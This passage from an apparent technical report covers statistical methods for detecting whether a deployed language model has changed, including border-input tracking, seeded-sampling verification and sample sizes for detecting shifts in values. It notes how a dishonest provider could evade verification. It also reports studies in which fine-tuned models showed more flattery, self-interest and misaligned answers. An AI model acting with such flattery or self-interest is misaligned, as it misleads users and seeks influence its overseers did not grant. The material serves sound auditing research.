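The case of two tokens shows how their result arises. Let *g* be the gap between the two logits. The probability of the leading token is

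*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*g*/*T*))

A small change in *g* changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*)/*T* times as much, and a single answer has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The Fisher information, which measures how precisely one answer pins down the gap, is the square of the first quantity divided by the second:

information = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*T*]² / [*p*(1 − *p*)] = *p*(1 − *p*)/*T*²

For small changes, the number of answers a test needs is inversely proportional to the information. Lowering the temperature increases 1/*T*², but if one token leads, it also pushes *p* toward 1 and shrinks *p*(1 − *p*). The table compares a tie with a gap of 1, which is a 73 to 27 percent split at temperature 1. The "answers" columns give the number needed from each model to detect a 0.1 increase in the gap with 80 percent power.

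| Temperature | Tie: information | Tie: answers | Gap of 1: information | Gap of 1: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 6,300 | 0.20 | 8,200 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1,600 | 0.42 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 65 | 0.005 | 590,000 |

When two tokens have equal logits, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 makes each answer 100 times as informative. When the logits differ by 1, each answer becomes more informative as the temperature falls to about 0.42. Below that, the information falls towards zero. For two tokens, the best temperature is always about 0.42 times the gap between their logits, so very low temperatures only help when the logits are nearly equal.

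Chauvin and colleagues prove the general version for a whole vocabulary. As the temperature approaches zero, the information approaches zero if a single token has the highest logit and grows without limit if two or more tokens tie for the highest. They call this contrast a phase transition. The tied case has exceptions only for changes that preserve the differences between the tied logits, and a random change to the weights has zero probability of doing that.

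The theorem concerns very small changes. If retraining changes which token is most likely, greedy decoding will show the change in one answer. But if retraining raises the probability of a verdict from 73 to 90 percent at temperature 1, the most likely token stays the same, and a test at temperature 0 can never detect the change.

### Finding and monitoring tied prompts

Chauvin and colleagues call a prompt with tied top tokens a border input. Their method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), finds such prompts by trial and error and needs only the text of the answers:

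1. Send a large number of very short prompts, usually one token long, three times each at temperature 0. Keep any prompt that gets more than one distinct first token.
2. Send each of these border inputs 50 times and store the answers as the reference.
3. Later, send five border inputs three times each and compare the answers with the reference.

This works because computers round logits to limited precision and small numerical errors vary from one request to the next, so a near tie can produce either token even at temperature 0. Without rounding, two logits would almost never tie exactly. On nine open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters, between 105 and 1,182 of 20,000 short prompts were border inputs.

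Under the simplest decision rule in the paper, a model counts as changed if any token appears in one set of answers but not the other. Three draws from an even split between two tokens all match a quarter of the time, so with three new answers to each of five prompts, this rule would wrongly flag an unchanged model about 76 percent of the time. Eight answers per prompt would bring the rate below 5 percent. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead average the total variation distance over the prompts. For each prompt, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of token frequencies. A change from an even split to a single token gives a distance of 0.5.

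The B3IT statistic was tested on copies of the nine models, altered in the same ways as in the study of log-probability tracking. An altered model gave a larger statistic than an unaltered one about 90 percent of the time, and still did so 87 percent of the time after a single step of fine-tuning on one example. Checking once an hour for a year would cost $2.20 at GPT-4.1 prices. The Hamming kernel test, also run at temperature 0, reached 61 percent for the same money and needed $67 to reach 88 percent. Log-probability tracking is cheaper than B3IT and somewhat more accurate, but most endpoints don't return log-probabilities.

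Sampling five prompts ten times each worked better than sampling one prompt 50 times, presumably because a change in the weights can leave a particular tie almost intact.

Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 inexpensive commercial endpoints from 34 providers and found at least one border input on 78 percent of them. Two endpoints were unusable because they hid the model's reasoning, which contains its first tokens. A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for another, so the tester has to search again for each model.

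In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight with a lasting change. The provider Together AI's public changelog confirms that one of these changes occurred when the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. Two more changes, both to a DeepSeek model at other providers, may reflect a similar swap. The other five are unexplained, much like the suspected changes found by log-probability tracking.

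### What a change on a tied prompt implies

Like log-probability tracking, B3IT can detect that something has changed but not whether the change affects the model's judgments. The size of the measured change is even less informative about this than it is in log-probability tracking, because a tiny shift in the weights can turn an even split between answers into a single answer.

A long period without an alarm is more informative about a model's values than an alarm is. A model whose weights and instructions haven't changed can't have acquired new values, and B3IT has a good chance of detecting even one step of fine-tuning. This reasoning fails if the provider treats some requests differently, for instance by sending only long conversations to a new model.

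A tester could also apply the idea to moral questions. Suppose a model that answers in one word is evenly split on a dilemma. If a new version says yes 52.5 percent of the time at temperature 1, it will say yes about 73 percent of the time at temperature 0.1. By the table above, the tester can detect the change with 65 answers per version at temperature 0.1, instead of 6,300 at temperature 1. But almost any retraining will shift a borderline verdict, so one shifted verdict is poor evidence of a change in values. A shift toward permissiveness on most of 40 borderline questions about lying would be better evidence. The tester should word half of the questions so that the permissive answer is "no", because the new version may just have become more likely to say yes in general.

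### Differences that arise with unchanged weights

The numerical errors that help B3IT are a nuisance for other comparisons. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each addition rounds back down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. In a language model, the order depends on the graphics card, the software and the batch, which is the group of requests that the server processes together. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components, other people's requests in the same batch can also affect which components handle a token.

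*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different completions. The lab also showed that specially written software can remove much of this variation on fixed hardware. Commercial services often use several kinds of hardware at once, so a customer should expect some variation even at temperature 0.

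These errors matter more at lower temperatures. An error of 0.01 in the gap between two tied tokens moves the probability of the favored token from 50 to 50.25 percent at temperature 1 and to 52.5 percent at temperature 0.1. At temperature 0, the error determines which token is chosen. Once one token differs, the rest of the text may differ too. Comparing one greedy answer from each model is therefore unreliable, although testers may assume that temperature 0 has removed the randomness. Chauvin and colleagues found that many endpoints behave differently at exactly 0 than at temperatures just above it, perhaps because the software has separate code for that setting.

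Storing weights or intermediate results at lower precision produces larger errors, but no natural line separates them from ordinary noise. For one Qwen model, Karvonen and colleagues found that switching between two standard software packages could shift the output about as much as compressing the model's stored intermediate results to 8 bits. They left the deviating package out of their main baseline, but admit that users must decide which differences to accept.

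Sampling cut-offs can have a more drastic effect. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* likeliest tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Every other token gets a probability of exactly zero. With top-p at 0.95, the dangerous answer with a 1 percent probability never appears, however many completions the tester collects. A cut-off can also magnify a small change. If a model says "yes" 79 percent of the time and top-p is 0.8, both "yes" and "no" remain possible. If the rate rises to 81 percent, "yes" reaches the threshold on its own and the model never says "no". Cut-offs can also make two different models look identical, so models that match at one positive temperature may no longer match at others.

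Errors in the sampling software can do similar damage. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that kept the sampler from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. Affected users sometimes got Thai or Chinese characters in reply to English prompts.

Among serving conditions, hidden system prompts are the most relevant to values, because an instruction can change a model's advice directly. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran on the social network X with modified system prompts, which they attribute to rogue employees or bad updates. A rejection caused by a system prompt is a false alarm for someone checking whether a provider swapped the weights, but not for someone who relies on the service for advice, since the advice has changed either way.

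### Comparing models with the same random numbers

A two-sample test requires many of its samples just to average out sampling noise. If both models use the same random numbers, most of that noise disappears.

Much of the software that runs language models samples with the Gumbel-max trick. It draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution named after Gumbel, multiplies it by the temperature, adds it to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. This yields exactly the softmax probabilities. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them. Karvonen and colleagues use this in a method called Token-DiFR:

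1. The provider generates a completion with a known seed.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and the completion through a trusted copy of the model, which gives the logits at every position in a single pass.
3. At each position, the verifier adds the same random numbers and finds the token with the highest total.
4. The score is that total minus the total of the token that the provider returned. The verifier caps very large scores and averages over many tokens.

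For example, suppose the logits are 2.0 for "yes" and 1.5 for "no", and at temperature 1 the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 2.4, so the verifier expects "no". If the provider returned "yes", the score is 0.1, which rounding errors might explain. If the random numbers were 0.3 and −0.5 and the provider returned "no", the score would be 1.3, which is much harder to explain by rounding.

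When the provider follows the agreed procedure, more than 98 percent of tokens match exactly. In tests on three open-weight models, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within about 300 tokens, at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Detecting 8-bit storage of intermediate results took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For two of the models, a few thousand tokens were also enough to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. For the third, a mixture-of-experts model, Token-DiFR detected the temperature change reliably only if the verifier used the same kind of hardware as the provider.

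Karvonen and colleagues also tried a simpler score, the average negative logarithm of each token's probability, which doesn't require the seed. A provider can defeat it by changing the temperature. When they adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit model until its average score matched the original model's, detection with this score fell almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

Shared random numbers would also make small changes in a verdict much easier to detect. Suppose one model says yes 57 percent of the time and another 49 percent. If both choose between "yes" and "no" with the same random numbers, they disagree on 8 percent of answers, always in the same direction. With 20 pairs of answers, each with a new seed, the tester has about an 80 percent chance of seeing at least one disagreement. With independent samples, the tester would need about 600 answers per model for the same power.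 Identical models would never disagree if the arithmetic were reproducible. In practice, near ties will cause a few disagreements, so the tester should check whether the scores are too large to be rounding errors.

Reproducing a model's sampled output requires the weights, the seed and the exact sampling procedure. A developer comparing two versions of its own model can do this easily, but most customers don't have access to all three. Decoding at temperature 0 uses no random numbers, so anyone with a trusted copy of an open-weight model can already spot-check a provider by comparing greedy answers. But a dishonest provider could serve the genuine model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one at every other temperature.

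### How often harmless settings cause a rejection

Miao and colleagues measured what happens to an audit when the model is genuine but its settings have changed. They built reference fingerprints for Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Flash from answers to their five multiple-choice questions, with no system prompt, a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.8 wherever the API allowed these settings. Then they changed the configuration in 26 ways and ran 100 audits for each combination of model and change. They changed temperature and top-p only for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Flash.

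At a significance level of 5 percent, an unchanged service should pass about 95 percent of the time. Eleven of the changes were minor, such as a neutral system prompt, a temperature between 0.8 and 1.2, or a lower limit on answer length. Claude passed at least 69 percent of the time under every minor change it received. The other three models often failed under some of them.

Four moderate changes were instructions to answer directly, use lowercase letters, distribute choices evenly or respond in JSON. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1 percent of the time under any of these, while results for Claude and GLM-5.3 varied widely. The largest changes included a persona, a long irrelevant text, an instruction to always pick the first option and temperatures of 0.2 or less. GPT-6 Sol never passed under the ones it received, and GLM-5.3 passed at most 6 percent of the time. Claude and DeepSeek Flash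 failed every time under most of the large changes but passed every time under some.

Some of these rejections are correct. An instruction to always pick the first option changes the answers to multiple-choice questions, and a good test should detect that. A request for lowercase letters is a better example of a harmless setting, yet it made the genuine DeepSeek Flash fail almost every audit. Because models vary, a tester also can't measure an audit's tolerance on one model and assume it holds for another. Testers would do better to run the audit on the genuine model under a few plausible configurations first, and treat a rejection as evidence of a swap only if it goes well beyond what those configurations produce.

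Questions about values would need the same check, because a neutral system prompt may affect the answers more or less than it affects a model's favorite numbers. Miao and colleagues' experiment doesn't measure this.

### Choosing the temperature

To support a claim about how a model behaves, the tester should use the temperature and cut-offs that people actually use. Two models can agree at temperature 0 and still differ greatly at temperature 1, while a change of answer at temperature 0 may reflect a shift of only a few percentage points in probability. If a company runs its chat assistant at 1 and its document checker at 0.2, it needs two comparisons, because a rare answer can be a hundred times as common in the assistant. A tester who can't see or choose the settings should collect answers through the product itself. Raising the temperature can help find rare harmful answers, since an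 answer with a 1 percent probability at temperature 1 has about a 9 percent probability at temperature 2 if it has one competitor. But the tester must then return to the normal setting to estimate how often users will see the harmful answer.

A temperature at or near zero is best for detecting whether anything has changed, but only on prompts where the tester already knows that the model's most likely tokens are tied. On ordinary prompts one token usually leads, and a low temperature hides small changes. A tester can send tied prompts every hour for about two dollars a year, and ask moral questions at the normal temperature whenever the results indicate a change. The moral questions also need a fixed schedule, because if a provider changes only certain kinds of conversation, the tied prompts may never detect it.

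## How many samples a small shift in values requires

After choosing the prompts, the temperature and a way to score the answers, a tester still has to decide how many answers to collect. Detecting a small shift takes far more answers than detecting a large one. The number needed also depends on how common the behavior was before the change, how much irrelevant text enters the test, and how many different prompts the answers come from.

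### The formula for two percentages

Suppose the reference model shows a behavior in a share *p*₁ of its completions and the tested model in a share *p*₂. A test then needs approximately this many independent completions from each model:

*n* = (*z*_α/2 + *z*_β)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The first *z* is the number of standard errors the observed gap must exceed to be significant, which is 1.96 at a significance level of 5 percent. The second is a safety distance that keeps random variation from pushing a real gap back below that threshold too often. For 80 percent power it is 0.84. The square of their sum is 7.85, so a change from 50 to 55 percent requires

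7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

completions from each model. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, uses the same kind of approximation. Other shifts need the following numbers:

| Change in rate | Completions per model |
|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 385 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% to 51% | 39,200 |
| 10% to 15% | 680 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |

Halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of samples required, and raising the power to 90 percent increases it by a third. If the tester already has a very large stored sample from the reference model, its term in the formula is almost zero, and detecting a change from 50 to 55 percent takes only about 780 new completions.

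Most of these sample sizes are affordable when the answers are one word long. At the prices Miao and colleagues paid for their audits, 1,560 answers would cost between 2 and 30 cents, and 39,200 would cost at most about $7.50. Long answers cost much more, and so does having people check a judge's labels.

The same change in odds is harder to detect when a behavior is rare. The table may obscure this because going from 1 to 2 percent is a doubling. Suppose retraining multiplies the odds of a "yes" by 1.22 on every prompt. A rate of 50 percent then becomes 55 percent, but a rate of 1 percent becomes only 1.22 percent, and detecting that takes about 36,000 completions. A tester looking for a general shift should therefore prefer prompts on which the reference model gives mixed answers.

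### Behaviors that almost never occur

When the tester cares about a rare behavior, the normal approximation behind the formula becomes unreliable. Suppose the reference model never encourages suicide and a new version does so once in 1,000 completions. The tester collects the same number of completions from each. If the models were the same, each occurrence would be equally likely to come from either one, and the probability that all *x* occurrences came from the same model would be 2 × (½)^*x*. Five occurrences against none give a p-value of 0.06 and six give 0.03, so the tester needs six to get below 0.05. To have an 80 percent chance of seeing at least six, the tester needs an expected count of 7.9, which takes about 7,900 completions per model. If the tester is looking only for an increase, five occurrences are enough and the number falls to about 6,700.

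Often the tester sees no occurrences at all. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing none in *n* completions is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about *e*^(−*np*), which is about 5 percent when *np* is 3. So after *n* completions with no occurrences, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, after 3,000 completions with no occurrences, the tester can rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 at that confidence level, but not 1 in 2,000.

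After 10,000 completions with no bad output, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that gives a million answers a day would produce 300 bad ones. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) warns for this reason that behavior nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent after release.

In an experiment from *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), one fine-tuned model failed in 8 of 100,000 sampled runs, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 16 failures per 100,000. A tester counting failures directly would need about 99,000 runs from each model to distinguish this one from a model that never fails. A batch of 512 runs, the size the paper uses for many of its checks, would usually contain no failures. The upper limit on the failure rate would then be about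 0.6 percent, more than 70 times the observed rate. The paper instead makes the failure more common artificially and extrapolates back to normal conditions. This takes far fewer runs, but the uncertainty grows with the distance of the extrapolation.

### Why a test for any difference misses a narrow shift

The calculations so far assume that the tester knows which behavior to count. An omnibus test has no such knowledge, and the MMD shrinks quickly when only some of the completions change. Suppose a fraction *q* of the tested model's completions come from a new distribution R, while the rest still come from the reference distribution P. Its average features are then (1 − *q*) times P's average plus *q* times R's average. The distance from P's average is *q* times the distance between P and R, and squaring it gives

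MMD(P, Q) = *q*² × MMD(P, R)

When the two models are the same, random variation in the MMD estimate is proportional to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of completions per model. The smallest MMD a test can detect is therefore roughly proportional to 1/*N*, so the number of completions needed grows as 1/*q*², where *q* is the fraction of answers that change. If 250 completions are enough when every answer changes, the test needs about 25,000 when 10% of answers change and about 2.5 million when 1% change.

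A targeted test does far better if the changed answers show a behavior that the reference model never shows. By the argument about six occurrences, it needs about 7.9/*q* completions, which is 79 for a tenth and 790 for one in a hundred. For a behavior that was already common, the targeted test also needs a number proportional to 1/*q*², and its advantage is only that it ignores irrelevant words. Take again answers that consist of one verdict and many irrelevant words, each varying independently. Detecting a change in the verdict from 50 to 55 percent then takes these numbers:

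| What the test compares | Completions per model |
|---|---|
| The verdict alone | 1,560 |
| The verdict and 49 other words (Hamming kernel) | 6,000 |
| The verdict and 499 other words (Hamming kernel) | 17,000 |

In this model, the penalty grows with the square root of the text's length. Words in real text depend on one another and many are predictable, so the actual penalty could be smaller or larger.

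Averaging over prompts also dilutes a shift. Gao and colleagues averaged over 25 prompts at a time. If a model changes its answers to only one of them, 24 of the 25 MMDs are zero, and the average is 1/25 of what it would be if all the answers had changed in the same way. The test then needs about 25 times as many completions. A tester who knew which prompt had changed would need about a fifth as many completions on that prompt as the averaged test does, and none on the others.

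Pooling several behaviors into a single score causes a similar problem, and there is a real example. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B on subtly harmful medical advice and measured how often its answers to unrelated questions were acceptable. In a preliminary run that covered seven traits, the overall rate fell by only 2.6 points compared with the original model, and the 95 percent interval ran from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4. Self-interest, one of the seven traits, fell by about 18 points. (Here it means accepting more resources or influence than a task requires.)

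Given the width of those intervals, the run had about a 16 percent chance of detecting a true overall fall of 2.6 points and about an 85 percent chance of detecting an 18-point fall in self-interest. The second figure makes the run look more sensitive than it was, because Kaplan singled out self-interest after seeing that it had moved. With new questions he measured a fall of 12 points, which the preliminary run would have detected only about half the time. Measuring self-interest alone was still clearly better for detecting the change than measuring all the traits together, even though it used only about 25 of the run's 282 prompts.

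### The worst case for whole texts

Could a cleverer omnibus test avoid these costs? Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, proved a limit that applies to every possible test. Let *k* be the number of possible outcomes and ε the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. (A change from 50 to 55 percent on a yes/no question makes ε equal to 0.1.) To distinguish identical distributions from ones at least ε apart, and be right two times out of three, the number of samples must be proportional to the larger of

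*k*^(2/3) / ε^(4/3) and *k*^(1/2) / ε²

Chan and colleagues also give a test that reaches this limit. The theorem doesn't specify the constant factor, so the figures here are meaningful only relative to one another. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives about 140 samples for two possible outcomes, 1,000 for a hundred and 10,000 for ten thousand. For the roughly 10²⁵⁵ possible completions of 50 tokens, it gives about 10¹⁷¹. Most of those completions are gibberish that no model would produce, but even if only three tokens were plausible at each position, the formula would still give about 10¹⁷.

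The limit is so high because it covers the case where different completions have nothing in common, so a test can learn only from repeated completions, as with the one-hot kernel. The limit describes the hardest pairs of distributions, so it doesn't contradict the success of practical tests. The Hamming kernel avoids it because it depends only on the frequencies of individual tokens, and using labels avoids it by making *k* small.

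A second theorem by Chan and colleagues concerns the squared distance between the two lists of probabilities, which is the MMD with the one-hot kernel. The number of samples needed to distinguish an MMD of zero from one of size *M* is proportional to √*b*/*M*, where *b* is an upper limit on the probability that two answers from the same model coincide. No test can improve on this in the worst case. Since the MMD is proportional to *q*², no choice of estimator can avoid the 1/*q*² growth in sample size when the tester measures differences this way.

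### More prompts or more answers per prompt

The formula for two percentages requires independent completions, and ten answers to the same moral question are not independent evidence about moral questions in general. If a model condemns one lie, it will probably condemn that lie again when asked a second time. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this similarity. It is 0 if answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if a model always answers a given prompt the same way. With *m* answers per prompt, the variance of the average is

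1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

times what it would be for independent answers. This factor is the design effect. For ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, it is 3.7, so 1,000 answers to 100 prompts are worth about 270 answers to 270 different prompts. Asking each of the 100 prompts a thousand times would still be worth only about 330.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well the design effect, which survey researchers have used for decades, predicts the uncertainty of language model evaluations. He drew sets of 100 grade-school math problems, some of which were variants of the same template with different names and numbers. The standard deviation of a small Qwen model's score across sets was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The intraclass correlation was 0.74, which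 makes 100 problems from 10 templates equivalent to only 13 independent ones. In a study of values, such variants would correspond to one dilemma repeated with different names.

The correlation can also be very low. Qiu found a typical value of about 0.03 for coding tasks from the same software project. A tester therefore has to estimate the correlation from a pilot study or earlier results. From a pilot with 15 other math questions, Qiu predicted that concentrating the problems on ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the measured factor was 3.52. This prediction accounted for the limited number of templates in the pool. The simple formula, which ignores this limit, gave only 2.77.

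Comparing both models on the same prompts removes much of the problem. If one dilemma makes both models say yes more often, that effect cancels when the tester subtracts one rate from the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts such a paired comparison needs:

*n* = (*z*_α/2 + *z*_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/*K*_A + σ_B²/*K*_B) / δ²

Here δ is the average difference the tester wants to detect, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of repeated answers to the same prompt, and *K*_A and *K*_B are the numbers of answers per prompt. ω² measures how much the true difference between the models varies from prompt to prompt. Collecting more answers per prompt reduces the second and third terms but leaves ω² unchanged.

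In Miller's example, a tester wants to detect a 3-point difference and can read each model's exact answer probabilities, which removes the noise from sampling answers. Miller calculates that this requires 969 questions, but he mistakenly uses 1/9 for ω². The correlation of 0.5 that he assumes between the models gives 1/12, so about 730 questions are enough. His second example has 198 questions and uses sampled answers. With the same correction, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7. Unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.

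Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. If a model's yes rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent across questions, lowering the temperature to zero leaves the variance of a single answer unchanged. All of that variance then comes from differences between questions, so repeating a question no longer reduces it.

How much pairing saves depends on what the tester wants to claim. Suppose the average yes rate is near 50 percent, ρ is 0.3, and the yes rates of the old and new versions have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts. Detecting a 5-point shift then takes:

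| Design | Prompts | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each model, 10 answers each | 580 | 5,800 |
| Same prompts, 10 answers each, claim about prompts in general | 157 | 1,570 |
| Same prompts, 1 answer each, claim about prompts in general | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| Same prompts, 10 answers each, claim about these prompts only | 110 | 1,100 |

The last row leaves out ω² because a claim about a fixed set of prompts involves no uncertainty about other prompts. A company that has listed the 110 questions it cares about can make such a claim, and repeating a question is then as good as adding a new one. Someone claiming that a model has become more tolerant of lying has to treat the prompts as a sample of all the questions people might ask about lying. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly separates noise in a model's answers from noise in the choice of questions,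 and reports that pairing can allow a test to detect differences several times smaller.

The two claims also call for different permutation tests. For a claim about fixed prompts, the tester reshuffles individual answers within each prompt, while for a claim about prompts in general, the tester should randomly swap all of a prompt's answers between the models at once. Five prompts allow only 32 combinations of swaps, so a two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/32, or 0.0625, however many answers the tester collects. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports a p-value at this minimum in one of its comparisons and treats the results as preliminary.

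Experiments on values often use few prompts. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) compared a model's answers to nine political questions before and after fine-tuning. The original model put more than 95 percent of its probability on a single answer for eight of the nine, and the fine-tuned models' answers were much more spread out. A few dozen answers per question would be enough to confirm a change that large, provided the test compares the whole distributions and not just the averages. But nine questions are a small sample of a model's political beliefs.

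### Several values at once

Testers usually care about more than one value. With ten values, the Bonferroni correction means testing each at a significance level of 0.5 percent. This raises the number of answers needed to detect a change from 50 to 55 percent from 1,560 to about 2,650 per value. With a hundred values, it would be about 3,700. The correction therefore adds fairly few answers per value, but if every value needs its own prompts, ten values take 26,500 answers per model in total.

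The *evalci* library offers two corrections that are less strict than Bonferroni. Holm's method sorts the *k* p-values from smallest to largest, compares them in turn with α/*k*, α/(*k* − 1) and so on, and rejects hypotheses until a p-value exceeds its threshold. It gives the same protection against false alarms as Bonferroni and never rejects fewer hypotheses. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th smallest p-value is at most *i*α/*k*, and rejects the hypotheses with the *i* smallest p-values. It allows more false alarms but limits their expected share among the reported changes. Suppose five values have p-values of 0.002, 0.012, 0.018, 0.03 and 0.4. Bonferroni reports one change, Holm reports two and Benjamini–Hochberg reports four. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first search for values to examine further, and Holm is better if each reported change will lead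 to an accusation or a recall.

A permutation test can also correct for several comparisons. The tester records the largest standardized difference among all the values at each reshuffle. After all the reshuffles, the tester checks which observed differences are larger than 95 percent of these maxima. When values tend to move together, this correction is less strict than Bonferroni. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) used a joint permutation threshold of this kind to test whether five changes of model version had altered how severely the models grade essays. The difference in severity exceeded the threshold for all five changes, even at a significance level of 1 percent.

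Averaging all the values into one score would avoid the Bonferroni correction, but it usually loses far more power than it saves. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) trained models to give a lower rating to one of the ten basic human values proposed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The rating of the chosen value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, depending on the model, while the others moved by an average of 0.2 to 0.6 points. If only one value in ten changes, the average over all ten changes by a tenth as much, but its standard error is about a third as large. Detecting the change in the average then takes ten times as many answers per value as testing only the value that changed, while testing all ten separately with Bonferroni takes 1.7 times as many.

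An average can also hide what kind of change occurred. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets known to cause harmful behavior outside the subject of the training. They measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in how often they showed each behavior.

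Their test set has about 400 items per behavior, with ten answers to each free-form prompt. If a behavior starts at 1 percent, 4,000 answers are enough to detect a rise of about 0.7 percentage points on those particular prompts. For a claim about prompts in general, the smallest detectable rise would be about 1.6 points, assuming a correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same prompt and no benefit from pairing. They fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset, though. Two training runs on the same data may turn out differently, so a claim about a dataset's effect on models in general would require repeating the training.

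### Shifts that studies have measured

Whether these sample sizes are practical depends on how large real shifts are. Even without deliberate changes, a model's answers vary somewhat over time. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* repeated identical prompts to Claude models after two to four weeks and got the same answer 97.5 to 98.8 percent of the time. The models' average stance moved by at most 0.007. If we treat the largest move as a change of 0.7 percentage points in a rate near 50 percent, detecting it would take about 80,000 independent answers on each date.

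Judgments about current politics seem less stable. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had several chatbots score presidential actions twice a day. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08–0.20 points more than two scores from the same day. For four of the model configurations, the difference grew to 0.46–0.62 points after 25 days, still less than the same-day gap of 0.67–0.88 points between them and other models. Question order may explain part of this drift, since it changed between days but not between the two runs on the same day.

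Updates to a model can have much larger effects. In one experiment from *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus reviewed the same 24 scientific papers and were told that about 30 percent of submissions are accepted. Opus 4.6 accepted 92 percent and Opus 5.5 accepted 12 percent. Nineteen papers went from acceptance to rejection and none went the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all 19 would go the same way about once in 260,000 times.

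Twenty-four papers were plenty to detect a shift of 79 points, but would be too few to detect a small one. If all changes go in the same direction, a test of their direction requires at least six changes to reach significance. With 24 papers, this test has 80 percent power only if the true shift is at least 31 points, and it would detect a 10-point shift about 3 percent of the time.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports another large change, this time in a model whose name stayed the same. In long conversations through the API in August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behavior, such as flattery, as positive behavior. In October the ratio was roughly reversed. The August figures come from an earlier benchmark run, so a difference in procedure could have contributed, but ChatGPT-4o gave about the same results both times, which makes this less likely.

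Kaplan's main experiment allows the most detailed calculation of power. He fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of harmful answers in the training data. Then he put 30 questions about self-interest to each copy, in six paraphrases and twice each, for a total of 360 replies. The reference was a copy trained only on correct advice. The power in the last column is the probability of detecting a true shift equal to the one measured, calculated from his standard errors:

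| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning before answering | Measured fall in acceptable replies | Smallest fall detectable with 80% power | Power for the measured fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | On | 12.1 points | 6.1 points | Over 99% |
| 75% | On | 1.2 points | 3.2 points | 18% |
| 25% | Off | 4.7 points | 8.0 points | 38% |

The fourth column is more useful for planning, because power for a measured shift mostly restates how significant the result was. In the second row, the nonsignificant result is fairly informative, since the test would have detected a 5-point fall about 99 percent of the time. These figures don't include variation between servers, which was up to 3 points for one unchanged model. In the third row, the test would have missed a 5-point fall more often than not. A more closely targeted test easily distinguished the third-row model from the reference copy. On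 240 medical questions that weren't in its training data, the model gave harmful advice 8 percent of the time, while the reference copy never did.

Kaplan also found that the language model that labeled the replies accounted for only 2 to 16 percent of the variability, and that most of the rest came from the tested models' own randomness. The paraphrases were correlated, with a design effect of up to 3. He concludes that adding questions would improve precision far more than using a better labeling model.

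Many published shifts are too small to detect with 360 replies. Kaplan cites an experiment by Dickson (2025) in which fine-tuning on insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.07 to 0.68 percent. By the formula for comparing two percentages, detecting that change takes at least about 1,600 independent answers per model. Kaplan calculates that telling 0.4 percent from 0.9 percent takes about 4,000. He argues that if all the answers come from eight questions, they count as only eight independent units, one per question.

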